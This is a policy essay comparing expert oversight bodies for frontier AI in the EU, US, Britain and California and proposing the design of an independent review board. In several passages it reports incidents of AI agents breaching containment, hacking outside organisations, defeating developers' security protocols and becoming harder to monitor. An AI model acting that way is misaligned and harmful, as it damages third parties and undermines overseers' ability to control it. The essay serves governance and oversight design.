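| Access | It can ask the AI Office to obtain a developer's documents | Any power over the developer, or an appeal if the AI Office refuses | Yes, to protect trade secrets |
| Publication | The secretariat must publish opinions without undue delay | A rule on publishing alerts | Unclear for alerts |
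| Duty to respond | A decision on each alert, and reasons when the AI Office refuses a document request | Reasons when the AI Office closes an alert, and any reply to an ordinary opinion | Unexplained |

The limits on access are meant to protect trade secrets and confidential data, according to the regulation's introduction, and a panel of 60 part-time members does need strict rules for handling a developer's files. The case for giving the panel more access is that outsiders can check very little. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter to EU leaders in which campaign groups and researchers argued that the Act's most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, and that the EU should be able to verify them. The panel could help verify them only if the AI Office shared the evidence.

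Paying experts only for work the AI Office requests is also deliberate, but harder to defend. An alert matters most when the AI Office has overlooked a danger, and in that case the Office will not have asked anyone to look into it.

The secretariat can withhold an opinion that would disclose business secrets or the EU's "strategic interests". This exception is wide, since the regulation does not define "strategic interests". Alerts are not on the list of things to publish. It makes sense to keep an alert secret while the AI Office investigates, because it might describe a weakness that others could exploit, but there is much less reason to do so after the investigation ends.

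The missing duty to give reasons looks more like an oversight, since the regulation's introduction doesn't explain the omission. The AI Office must tell the AI Board before it acts on an alert, but doesn't have to when it closes one. The Office could ignore a warning from most of the panel, and the member states and the public might not find out.

### The record so far

*Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* (Zenner, 2025) described the panel as one of Europe's most influential digital governance bodies before it had any members. The panel's first important work was a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about incidents in which companies had lost control of their models. The agenda also included whether people can still monitor what new models are doing, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems.

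Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, called the meeting. She cited incidents involving OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and independent organisations that evaluate models, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Because the incidents involve evaluators, the panel may have to discuss one at a member's own employer, which makes the gap in the independence rules more serious.

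Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. According to Constantin's account of that report in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests.

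Mondaq dates the AI Office's first formal requests to 29 August, six weeks before the special meeting. They dealt with security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. Punto Informatico wrote that the Office had sent its requests on the panel's advice, which seems to give the panel too much credit.

The panel's documented contribution was to supply questions, after the October meeting, for the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the AI Office asked the companies about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had changed as a result. Uuk notes that the Commission also wanted to know about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. This topic had been on the October agenda.

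So the AI Office took at least some of the panel's advice within weeks. But outsiders cannot tell which questions came from the panel or whether the AI Office would have asked them anyway. The regulation also gives the panel no automatic right to read the companies' answers to requests the AI Office makes on its own initiative.

The panel met in person for the first time on 23 November, at its second regular meeting. The AI Office described its enforcement work and invited members to propose topics. The members then discussed the scope of their first work on five subjects:

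- methods for evaluating models
- cyber risk
- harmful manipulation and other social risks
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks
- loss of control

The Commission's account of the meeting mentions no published opinion or alert. Six months after their appointment, the members were still deciding what to study first. The lack of an alert over the summer's attacks is weak evidence about whether the panel is willing to send one, because an alert is meant to make the AI Office act, and the Office was already asking questions by the end of August.

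### Did the October meeting widen the panel's role?

The October meeting expanded what the panel does without changing its remit. Most of the tasks listed in Article 68 concern methods, classification and warnings, but by November the panel was also helping to investigate two named companies. The article allows this because the panel's role under it is to support enforcement in general, and the listed tasks are only examples. The panel could therefore take on more of this work, or lose it, without an amendment.

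The change came from the Commission. Virkkunen called the meeting, and the AI Office decided what to do with the questions. The November invitation to propose topics gives members somewhat more influence over the agenda, although the regulation already let them start their own work. The invitation would matter more if the AI Office agreed to fund a topic it had not chosen.

How far the panel can go in this direction also depends on a legal dispute. Constantin reports that some lawyers argue the Act's research exemption puts models still in testing out of reach. A Commission official told the press that the rules do not apply during testing, but do once a model gets out of its test environment and affects the EU market.

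If the courts agree with the Commission, the panel can advise on what happened after a model has escaped. If they agree with the lawyers, the AI Office probably could not compel answers about the escape until the developer released the model. Either way, the Act would give the panel little basis for advice while a developer is testing a dangerous model and nothing has gone wrong yet.

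## Who does this work for frontier AI in the United States and Britain?

The EU wrote its scientific panel into law, but the central governments of the United States and Britain apparently have no standing independent board for frontier AI. Government institutes, private evaluators and developers do parts of a board's work.

Both governments have announced new AI bodies since October 2026, but politicians and officials run them. President Trump, who calls AI "super intelligence", announced a Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to coordinate federal policy and keep the country ahead. Four officials, including National Intelligence Director Jay Clayton, lead it and report to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced a Cabinet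 committee on AI, which he will chair, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

Trump has also commissioned a report on AI risks from his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). The council is a standing group with members from outside government, but it covers all of science and does not routinely help examine developers' models. David Sacks, a technology investor who was Trump's AI czar until earlier this year, now serves on it.

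### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

The US government has its own testers. The Biden administration founded the AI Safety Institute in 2023 within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department's measurement agency. Leading developers voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with the institute and to follow the administration's testing guidelines. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

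The word "safety" disappeared from the centre's name in 2025, but the centre kept evaluating models, so the new name was weak evidence of mandate drift. The leadership turnover in 2026 is stronger evidence. The government hired a director in April and fired them within days. The replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute has been acting director since.

The centre also stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems performed. In August, members of Congress began asking why. The reason could be a staff shortage, secrecy about dangerous capabilities, or a wish to spare companies embarrassment, but people outside the government cannot tell which.

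The centre is also short of money. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. Even OpenAI, whose models the centre would be testing, has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

A bigger budget would not solve everything, because testing methods are also underdeveloped. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies how to evaluate AI agents, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world. When an agent books a flight, for example, older tests check only whether it booked the right one. Testers will miss any serious mistake it made along the way unless they examine every step.

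### Does a line to the White House help?

In November the Associated Press reported that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The account comes from two former officials who spoke anonymously, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. An informal arrangement also leaves few documents to check, so details of the account could be wrong.

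Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, argues that the administration is treating model safety as a national security matter that needs secrecy and executive discretion. He thinks officials should explain such decisions in public. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights nonprofit, says it is unclear what the government's testers are supposed to add if developers are also setting up their own evaluations and hiring outside firms.

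Others think being closer to Trump could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. This is plausible for an office with $10 million and no permanent head. Even an excellent technical report does little good if no decision-maker reads it, and the White House can act on a warning faster than a unit several levels down in the Commerce Department can.

But the argument from influence is much stronger for advisers who publish. If the centre warned the public about a model and the White House did nothing, everyone could see the disagreement. Without published reports, outsiders cannot tell whether the White House followed the centre's advice, ignored it or had it rewritten. The centre was never independent of the executive branch in the way a board should be, so its publications were the main check on how the White House treated its advice, and it stopped publishing them before the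 reported change.

### Britain's institute and its first advisory board

Britain started with something closer to a board. In April 2023 the government announced a £100 million taskforce on advanced AI, which soon became the Frontier AI Taskforce. It researched AI safety and advised ministers. In its progress report that September, the taskforce argued that a neutral third party had to develop the tests for AI systems; otherwise AI companies would be "marking their own homework".

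The same report named seven members of an external advisory board, according to Computer Weekly's *Government AI taskforce appoints new advisory board members*. They included Yoshua Bengio, who now sits on the EU's scientific panel; Paul Christiano, who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board three years later; and Helen Stokes-Lampard, the chair of the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges.

The other four all worked for the government in some capacity: the head of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, a deputy national security adviser, the chief scientific adviser for national security, and Matt Clifford, the prime minister's representative for that autumn's AI Safety Summit. They brought useful knowledge of security threats, but a serving official cannot easily tell the public that the government has made a mistake. The board also advised a taskforce with no power over developers, so developers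 did not wait for the board's opinion before releasing a model.

In November 2023 the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, and in February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI). The government said at first that the advisory board would continue under the new institute. It is unclear whether the board still meets.

The institute is now one of the best-regarded testing bodies in the world, but it depends on the developers' consent. Rowe's *MPs on AI* reports that in 2024 a committee of MPs found the institute had been unable to test some developers' models before release, although the companies had agreed to this testing at the summit. By May 2026 the government had told Parliament that the institute had "engaged with all the frontier companies" before they deployed their models, including Anthropic over its Mythos model, according to a debate published by Westminster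 Brief. That sounds like progress, but "engaged with" could mean anything from full testing to a few meetings.

The institute also advises the prime minister. In late November 2026 it sent Burnham a letter about the risks, and he read parts of it to a committee of senior MPs on 30 November. The institute believed, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*. Burnham then asked the institute to publish the letter.

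This is roughly how a board's advice should reach the person who decides, and the warning was inconvenient for a government that wants AI to bring economic growth. The episode also supports the view that advisers gain influence by being close to decision-makers. But the public saw the letter because Burnham wanted to use it. An independent board would not need a prime minister's permission to publish, and its members would not be part of the government they were warning.

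### What the Commons committee wants

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a cross-party group of 11 MPs, has proposed giving this work a legal basis. In October it heard evidence from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns. It immediately put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, as it recounts in *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). AISI and senior officials appeared last.

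Its first report followed on 18 November. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety, including the lack of statutory powers to access models and of independent verification of developers' safety claims.

AISI cannot require a company to show it a model before release or to disclose an incident. If its testers think a model is dangerous and the developer disagrees, neither they nor ministers can stop the release. The developers told the MPs that they would not release unsafe models, but each company sets its own safety threshold and judges whether its models meet it.

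The MPs want the government to introduce an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* describes how the new system would work:

- Ministers decide which risks society should accept, and answer to Parliament for the decision.
- AISI gives them the technical evidence but does not become a regulator.
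- A new regulator, separate from AISI, enforces the limits. It can require independent verification, pause risky training or testing, and delay, prohibit or suspend a model's use.
- Developers of designated high-risk systems have to substantiate their safety claims and give independent evaluators "meaningful access".
- An important change in a system's capabilities, safeguards or use triggers a new assessment.

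These rules would apply while a company is still developing a system, which would avoid the EU's dispute over whether its Act covers models in testing. The plan also treats how dangerous a model is and how much danger is acceptable as separate questions.

Verification will be weak if "meaningful access" turns out to mean that a developer need only let evaluators query a model for a week. The committee's plan also has no independent board to advise the new regulator, which would rely on AISI and on evaluators. Neither is well placed to say that the limits are wrong, because AISI's officials work for the government that sets them and evaluators examine particular systems.

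Jurisdiction is the harder problem because, as the committee acknowledges, most of the leading models are developed by firms based in the United States and China, outside Britain's legal reach. Britain could still make access a condition of selling a model there, and a developer might comply to keep its British customers. This would not help much with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because nobody can reliably recall the copies once they have spread.

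The committee can only recommend. The government normally has two months to respond to a select committee, so its answer should come in January 2027. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published in September by a second parliamentary committee, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, had already found that many regulators deal with some of the harms from AI but no single body coordinates them.

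Burnham has moved some way towards the MPs' position. In late November he said that independent experts should be able to check whether developers are managing their risks, and he wants the G20 countries to agree on this when Britain holds the group's presidency in 2027. In Britain, he offered developers AISI's help with independent evaluation, which they remain free to decline.

### California's verifiers

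California has gone further than the US federal government. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in 2026. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes an approach in which developers design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies check the claims. This approach works only if the state has people who can check them.

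California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws in September that should help to supply independent reviewers of AI systems. SB 813 sets up a framework to certify independent verification organisations, which would review AI models for safety risks and recommend how to reduce them. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors, who assess whether systems comply with state law, and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity.

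In *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), California Governor Newsom cited reports of AI agents defeating their developers' security protocols. According to Random Lengths News, the order told state agencies to speed up both laws and brought in four outside experts to recommend further changes. They were the technology executive Jason Goldman, the professors Gillian Hadfield and Rob Reich, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office. Reich had advised the US AI Safety Institute.

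The resulting report, which Newsom unveiled on 18 November, proposes compulsory independent testing throughout a model's training, development and use. The state would set basic safety standards and license verification organisations to turn those standards into tests. These organisations would get "sufficient access" to the models and give state regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The state could revoke the licence of an organisation that lost its independence or lacked expertise.

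The experts suggested that the state consider assigning evaluations to auditors, which would ease the pressure that METR's Rif Saurous described. This would work best alongside the proposal on unredacted findings, because the developer could then neither choose the auditor nor edit what the regulator reads.

Jefferson Public Radio reports that the experts also want to fund CalCompute, a public computing service, with a surcharge on the fees developers pay auditors. That could give researchers outside the companies more computing power but would make each evaluation more expensive.

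Other proposals concern emergencies. Developers would have to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days. State officials could order a developer to shut down a model if there was compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of the model. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the danger, and the Office of Emergency Services would investigate afterwards.

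All of these powers need new legislation. The legislature returns on 7 December, and Xavier Becerra will succeed Newsom as governor. Becerra has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers, but has made no such promise about assigning auditors, the proposal that would do most for auditors' independence.

Even if the legislature adopts everything, California will have licensed verifiers but no board. Each verifier would examine the models assigned to it, and the state would have to compare their findings and decide whether its own standards were still good enough. It has sought that kind of advice from outside experts twice, in 2024 and 2026, and assembled a new group each time. The first group's report led to SB 53, so temporary advisers can be influential. But they disband after reporting, and nobody is responsible for following up on their recommendations.

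California also shows how small the pool of experts is. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped write the report *Trust but Verify*, is now Anthropic's chief global affairs officer and publicly welcomed the November proposals. Dean Ball, who advised on the report, has joined OpenAI. Michael Chen, another of the report's writers, now works at the state's Office of Emergency Services. All three finished their work on the report before moving, so their moves don't discredit it.

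### The developers' own standards authority

The largest developers are planning a body of their own. The idea goes back to 14 July 2026, when Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, called for a US-led Frontier AI Standards Body. Under his proposal, developers would submit models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Participation would be voluntary at first, then required for deploying a model in the United States once the process had been shown to work.

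Hassabis took the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) as his model. FINRA is a private organisation funded by the American brokerage firms it oversees. Firms that sell investments to the public generally have to join. FINRA writes rules for its members, inspects the firms, and can fine or expel them. A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises FINRA and has to approve most of its rules.

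For a few weeks, it seemed the government might adopt a similar plan. Three days after Hassabis published his proposal, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a plan modelled on FINRA, according to *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy. But a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the administration. On 15 September, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

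Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch a body tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, citing a report in The Information. It would set standards for testing models before release and reporting incidents, and it would certify outside auditors. The plan does not yet specify how the body would enforce any of this. No launch had been reported by the start of December.

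The current plan for the Standards Authority leaves out government oversight, a serious departure from its model, FINRA. FINRA's rules have force because a brokerage firm cannot leave and keep selling to the public, and because the SEC can overrule FINRA if it is too lenient with its members. A developer that disliked the Standards Authority's verdict could apparently leave.

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, who between them have worked on AI at the National Security Agency, the national standards institute and policy institutes, think a FINRA-style body under a government supervisor could work. But they identify several difficulties even with that version:

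- **Independence.** The body would live on industry money. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the companies that issued bonds paid the agencies that rated them, and the ratings turned out to be far too generous. FINRA gives public representatives a majority on its board, but these people can acquire conflicts of interest of their own. Critics call this "composition drift".
- **Secrecy.** Tests for dangerous capabilities would produce information of military value, and a body with early access to every leading model would be a prime target for spies. If intelligence agencies took control of it to protect those secrets, the public would learn little from its work.
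- **Legitimacy.** Other governments may not accept the verdict of an American body that American companies pay for. The public may not trust it either if it ignores jobs and privacy.
- **Access.** Developers now grant access one release at a time, under confidentiality agreements. Unless they guarantee it, the body can examine only what they choose to show it.
- **Measurement.** The science of testing these models is immature, and a certificate can become outdated when the developer changes the model.

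They suggest certifying a company's testing and monitoring procedures, since a test of one model on one day soon goes out of date. They also want money from outside the industry to pay for writing the standards. This would address the weakest part of the companies' plan, because developers have the expertise to say how a test works but also an obvious interest in what counts as passing it.

A voluntary body still has some advantages. The companies can start without waiting for Congress, and common rules on incident reports would be better than three incompatible sets. A future regulator could also adopt the body's methods. The danger is that politicians treat the body's existence as a reason not to create the regulator.

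### The auditors in the White House accord

The Trump administration has so far preferred self-policing. On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord. The companies agreed to work with "independent auditors" who would assess whether their AI systems work as intended. They also promised to try to prevent them from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.

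The first of these commitments sets an odd standard for a safety audit, because a system can work exactly as its designers intended and still be dangerous. For instance, a criminal could use a system designed to find software flaws. The standard is still a useful check on loss of control, because an agent that breaks out of its test environment is plainly not working as intended. But the auditor would be checking whether the system does what its developer intended, and somebody else would have to judge whether those intentions were acceptable.

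The accord is not legally binding, and by November the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies. A company could therefore hire a weak auditor or withhold a bad report without legal penalty under the accord. The Super Intelligence Force might do the monitoring, but its stated job is to coordinate the government and help the country lead in AI, which may conflict with publicising a leading company's failures.

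On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline for legislation that would require independent safety testing and let the government block models it considered unsafe. Evaluators would work inside the companies with "employee-like access", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) similarly proposes independent examiners inside companies, modelled on federal oversight of large banks and nuclear plants. Both proposals would need a federal authority with power over developers. Like reactor regulators before it, that authority would have to judge a technology that the companies understand better than it does.

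The table shows how much of a board's work each body does, as of early December 2026. The California row assumes that the legislature adopts the November proposals, and the Standards Authority row describes a plan.

| Body | Sees models before release | Independent of developers' money | Advises an authority that can stop a release | Publishes findings | Anyone has to respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
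| CAISSI | If developers agree | Yes | No | Stopped by August 2026 | No |
| UK AI Security Institute | If developers agree | Yes | No, ministers lack the power | Sometimes | No |
| California's licensed verifiers | Yes, by law | No, developers pay, though the state might choose the verifier | Yes, in emergencies | Unredacted to the state; unclear for the public | Unclear |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Probably, if developers agree | No | No | Unclear | Unclear |
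| Auditors under the White House accord | Unclear | Unclear | No | Unclear | No |

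## How could a board for frontier AI be set up?

Several researchers have designed parts of a board for frontier AI. One of the more detailed plans is in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), which covers a scenario where the US government has taken control of the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and runs it as a single project. AGI here means AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of mental work. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should take control, but makes seven proposals for making such a project less dangerous, including a board of experts.

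### A board inside a government project

Civilians would lead the board, although the project would have military uses, and board members would need enough technical knowledge to judge a safety case. Hastings-Woodhouse bases her method of appointment partly on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's. The National Academy of Sciences keeps a list of qualified people to help the president choose that board's members.

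But the defence board can only advise, and hers would have approval power. Congress would authorise it to permit or forbid the training of a large model at a new level of computing power, and the use of a finished model for particular kinds of research inside the project. The project would have to stop at several checkpoints while developing a model:

1. before the main training run, once the plans are final
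2. after that run, but before the further training that shapes how the model behaves
3. before staff start using the model for research or other work
4. whenever the project wants to give the model access to more systems, data or computing power

At each checkpoint the technical team would present a safety case, and the board would have to approve the next step by a supermajority. Hastings-Woodhouse doesn't say how large the supermajority should be. If the board had five members, like the defence board, and needed a two-thirds majority, four would have to agree, so any two could stop the project. A simple majority would be enough for decisions that are easy to reverse, such as approving a new way of testing models.

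Most of these checkpoints come long before a public release, because a model can cause harm while it is inside the project. A spy could steal it, or it could escape human control during training. Junior staff could therefore halt a training run immediately if they saw a danger. More senior people would have to agree to a longer halt, and the board would make the final decision on whether to resume.

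Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that nobody can yet write a complete safety case for a model much more advanced than today's. Since the project could not pass a checkpoint without one, she concludes that pauses are likely. Her reasoning is consistent, but a government that started the project to get ahead of China might not tolerate the pauses for long.

### What carries over to private developers

Parts of this plan work only because one government runs one project.

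| Part of the plan | In a government project | With private developers |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The board gets the same access as contractors on the site | The law has to grant access and protect trade secrets |
| Pauses | No American rival can overtake the project | The same rules have to bind every developer |
| Orders to stop | The board or the president gives them | A regulator gives them, and the company can go to court |
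| Checkpoints and safety cases | Part of the project's own procedure | Much the same, but the law has to require them |
| Expert members | Independent of the project | Independent of every developer |

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes phasing in similar checks for private companies. A company would first have to tell the government about a planned frontier training run. Later it would submit a risk assessment, and eventually it might need a regulator's approval before starting the run, as it would for a rocket launch. Regulators could also require approval before release. To enforce these rules, governments could allow only compliant companies to build up large stocks of advanced chips.

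At least one developer now accepts much of this. Legislation that Anthropic's Dario Amodei outlined in November 2026 would require risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally, according to Common Dreams. So early checkpoints can apply to private companies too. But Belfield and Amodei both leave the decision to the government rather than giving a board of experts the power to approve a model.

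### Does the nuclear comparison mislead?

Hastings-Woodhouse borrows a lot from nuclear oversight, which many critics consider a poor guide to AI. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that apply lessons from the nuclear field to AI. She lists the usual objections: AI has uses throughout the economy, software is hard to detect, private companies do most of the work, the technology changes quickly, and experts disagree about the danger.

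Hatz replies that a comparison can help even when the two things differ. It can supply concepts, show what will not work, and get people to take ambitious proposals seriously. But her selection of works favours this conclusion, because she included only those that both studied a nuclear case or theory and made recommendations for AI. Her 43 works therefore exclude any that dismissed the comparison without doing both.

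The comparison holds for a board in some ways, because a few operators run an expensive and possibly catastrophic activity and know more about it than the regulator does. Belfield adds that the AI industry is easier to oversee in one respect, because many steps in the supply chain depend on only one to three companies.

AI differs from nuclear power in how well its risks can be measured and how quickly it changes. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission expects evidence that a reactor design would have a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years. Nobody can calculate a comparable figure for losing control of a model. A reactor also stays much the same for decades, while a developer can change a model in weeks. An AI board could copy the nuclear boards' rights to information and to a reasoned reply, but it would need much shorter deadlines and could not rely on numerical limits.

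### Advice or approval?

The best argument for giving a board approval power is that an authority can ignore advice when it matters most. A developer close to a release will lose money by waiting, and a government that wants its country to lead in AI also has a reason to hurry. Hastings-Woodhouse points to the Interim Committee of 1945, which advised the US president on nuclear energy. Its panel of four physicists could only advise and had no votes on the committee. She wants the experts on an AI board to be full members whose decisions bind the project.

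Geoffrey Hinton, a prominent AI researcher, also wants an independent authority to examine companies' evidence before a release. According to Libnanews' *AI*, his model is drug regulation. In the United States, however, the FDA approves drugs and its expert committees only advise. His comparison supports giving an authority the power to block a release, but that authority need not be a panel of experts.

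The best argument for letting a board only advise is that the acceptable level of risk is partly a question of values, which elected politicians should settle. Hastings-Woodhouse shares some of the worry about unelected experts, and would confine her board to technical safety. She admits that the boundary is blurred, since fear of a foreign rival could affect how much risk the members accept. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, approval power would also make a federal board's members easier to dismiss.

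Whether the board should have approval power depends on who runs the project. In a government project, the same body runs the project and has authority over it, as at the Department of Energy, which has withheld documents from its own safety board. No separate regulator could step in, so there is a good case for giving the board approval power despite the risks. Private developers can have a separate regulator, which answers to elected politicians and can hold the approval power itself.

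A board for private developers should therefore advise without a veto, but its advice should carry a duty to respond, and a standstill should give it time to do its work. The developer could not take the next step, and the regulator could not permit it, until the board had reported or its time had run out.

The government could still get around this by leaving seats empty and waiting for the deadline to pass. To discourage that, the standstill could last 60 days whenever the board had too few members to meet, which would give developers a reason to want the seats filled. The permanent staff could then report in the board's place.

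### Where the board would sit

In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier discuss the choices facing a company that wants its own board. A board within the company gets information more easily, but managers can disband it. A separate organisation under contract is more independent and can make decisions that bind the company, but it may wait longer for information.

A public board could avoid most of this trade-off if a statute gave it independence and a right to see the files. It should advise a regulator that can delay or stop a model, but have its own staff and budget. The United States has no such federal regulator for AI, so Congress would have to create both the regulator and the board.

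Britain and California might get there sooner if their legislatures adopt the powers proposed in November 2026. California's proposals would also let the state cap the use of AI to build more advanced AI, according to Random Length News. An official setting that cap would need technical advice. *Trump v. Slaughter* concerned the president's power over federal officials, so how far a governor could interfere with a Californian board would depend on state law.

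### Members, and the dispute over who is an expert

Most of the company boards that Schuett and colleagues looked at had between 10 and 20 members. They suggest that the number should grow with the workload, which can be roughly estimated for frontier AI. Belfield expected only a few companies to carry out frontier training runs, once or twice a year each. If five developers each produced two such models a year, and each model needed three reviews (before training, before internal use and before release), the board would have 30 reviews a year. With four members on each review, each member of a twelve-person board would do ten a year, which is a half-time job.

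Twelve members would also be enough for the chair to find four for the review even if conflicts of interest forced five to step aside. Members could serve four-year terms, with three terms ending each year, and stay up to a year longer if no successor had arrived. The quorum could be a majority of the members in office, with a minimum of five, so that a few empty seats could not stop the board from acting the way they stopped the defence board.

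An outside body such as the National Academy of Sciences could propose three people for each seat, and the head of the regulator could choose one. The first appointments are especially important. In 2019 Google closed an outside AI council a week after announcing it, following protests over some of its members. Schuett and colleagues would allow members to be removed only for a special reason and by a special majority, and never for their substantive decisions.

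Agreeing on who counts as an expert is harder. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts, most of whom hadn't heard of basic ideas about catastrophic risk. Those who knew the ideas tended to think the risks were more serious. She would therefore choose board members for their knowledge of these risks rather than for how much they have published on machine learning.

This is sensible, but it could fill the board with people who already agree with each other. The survey cannot show whether learning about the risks makes people worry, or whether worried people are more likely to learn about them. The selectors could also test candidates by giving each one a safety case with hidden mistakes and seeing who finds them. Someone who doubts that AI will ever escape human control may still be very good at spotting problems such as missing test logs.

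Some seats should also go to particular specialists, as Morse and colleagues suggested for the UN panel. A frontier AI board would need people who know cybersecurity, biology, model testing and training methods, and at least one safety engineer from another dangerous industry.

### Conflicts of interest

Most people who understand frontier models have worked with the companies that make them. Morse and colleagues would close the UN panel's core committee to people with current jobs or significant consulting work in industry or government, but not to former employees. They would also let up to three people with industry ties join each working group.

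A board that reviews individual companies needs stricter rules for members who used to work for a developer, because they may still own shares in it. They should give up those shares before joining. Members could also sit out any case that involves a company they worked for in the past two years, and wait a year after leaving the board before taking a job with a developer. Members from an evaluation organisation should sit out cases about its clients. Engineers who work for a developer could still explain its model to the board as witnesses, without a vote.

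If these terms left too few candidates, the two-year rule would be the safest to shorten, because the public could see which cases a member had joined and judge the result.

### Staff, money and the auditors' work

Half-time members cannot read thousands of pages of test results alone. A permanent technical staff of about 30 could do the first reading, follow each developer from one model to the next, and keep track of its past promises. At an assumed full cost of $350,000 each, the staff would cost $10.5 million a year. Twelve members at $150,000 each would add $1.8 million, and secure rooms, computers and travel might bring the total to about $15 million. That is 50% more than the US government's AI testing centre gets, but less than the $20 million that Schuett and colleagues give for Meta's Oversight Board in 2023.

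Nguyen and colleagues would let AI companies pay for shared testing tools, but not for writing the standards. The board would give advice on those standards, so taxes should pay for the board. The legislature could set its budget several years ahead, which would make it harder to punish the board for an unwelcome opinion.

The board would leave most testing to government institutes and independent evaluators. Auditors can also do a lot, and Hatz found proposals to let private firms audit companies' management and security while public bodies evaluate the most safety-critical aspects of the models. Even with good auditors, a board would be useful because it could compare companies. If it had seen five companies' files, for example, it could notice that all five relied on the same weak test and tell the regulator to change the standard.

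However, Schuett and colleagues warn that teams inside a company may assess risks less thoroughly if they expect a board to catch their mistakes. The developer should therefore still have to prove that its model is safe, and each of the board's letters should list what the members did not examine.

### Access without leaks

For each review, the board would need the model itself, the raw test logs, incident reports, monitoring records and the unedited findings of any evaluators inside the company. The regulator would have to enforce the board's requests. Even then, a company can mislead a board by sending documents late or hiding the important page in a very long document. Schuett and colleagues recommend checking several sources against each other.

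A board for frontier AI could also hear technical objections from a developer's employees. Hastings-Woodhouse describes a Nuclear Regulatory Commission procedure in which a panel of three people, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, considers the employee's objection. She proposes letting a representative speak for an employee who wants to remain anonymous. An AI board could offer a developer's staff the same protection.

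All this access would make the board a target for spies, like the industry body that Nguyen and colleagues worry about. The board could reduce the danger by never holding a copy of a model and by reading the most sensitive files in secure rooms. Some danger would remain, since even its members' notes would show which safeguards had failed at which company.

Every voting member should be able to read the main evidence, unlike on the EU's panel, where only three members are allowed to see a developer's documents. Members would therefore need security clearances, which take time and might exclude good foreign candidates.

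### Triggers, votes and publication

A review should start before a very large training run, before a model begins to help with AI research inside the company, before release, and after a serious incident. Any four board members could also open a review.

"Very large" is hard to define. Developers often discover what a model can do only after training it, so Belfield uses computing power as a rough guide to danger. Hastings-Woodhouse reports that OpenAI tested its models after a twofold increase in effective compute, Anthropic after a fourfold increase and Google DeepMind after a sixfold increase. Effective compute counts improvements in algorithms as well as computing power. The board could begin with a twofold threshold and advise the regulator to raise it if the reviews kept finding nothing.

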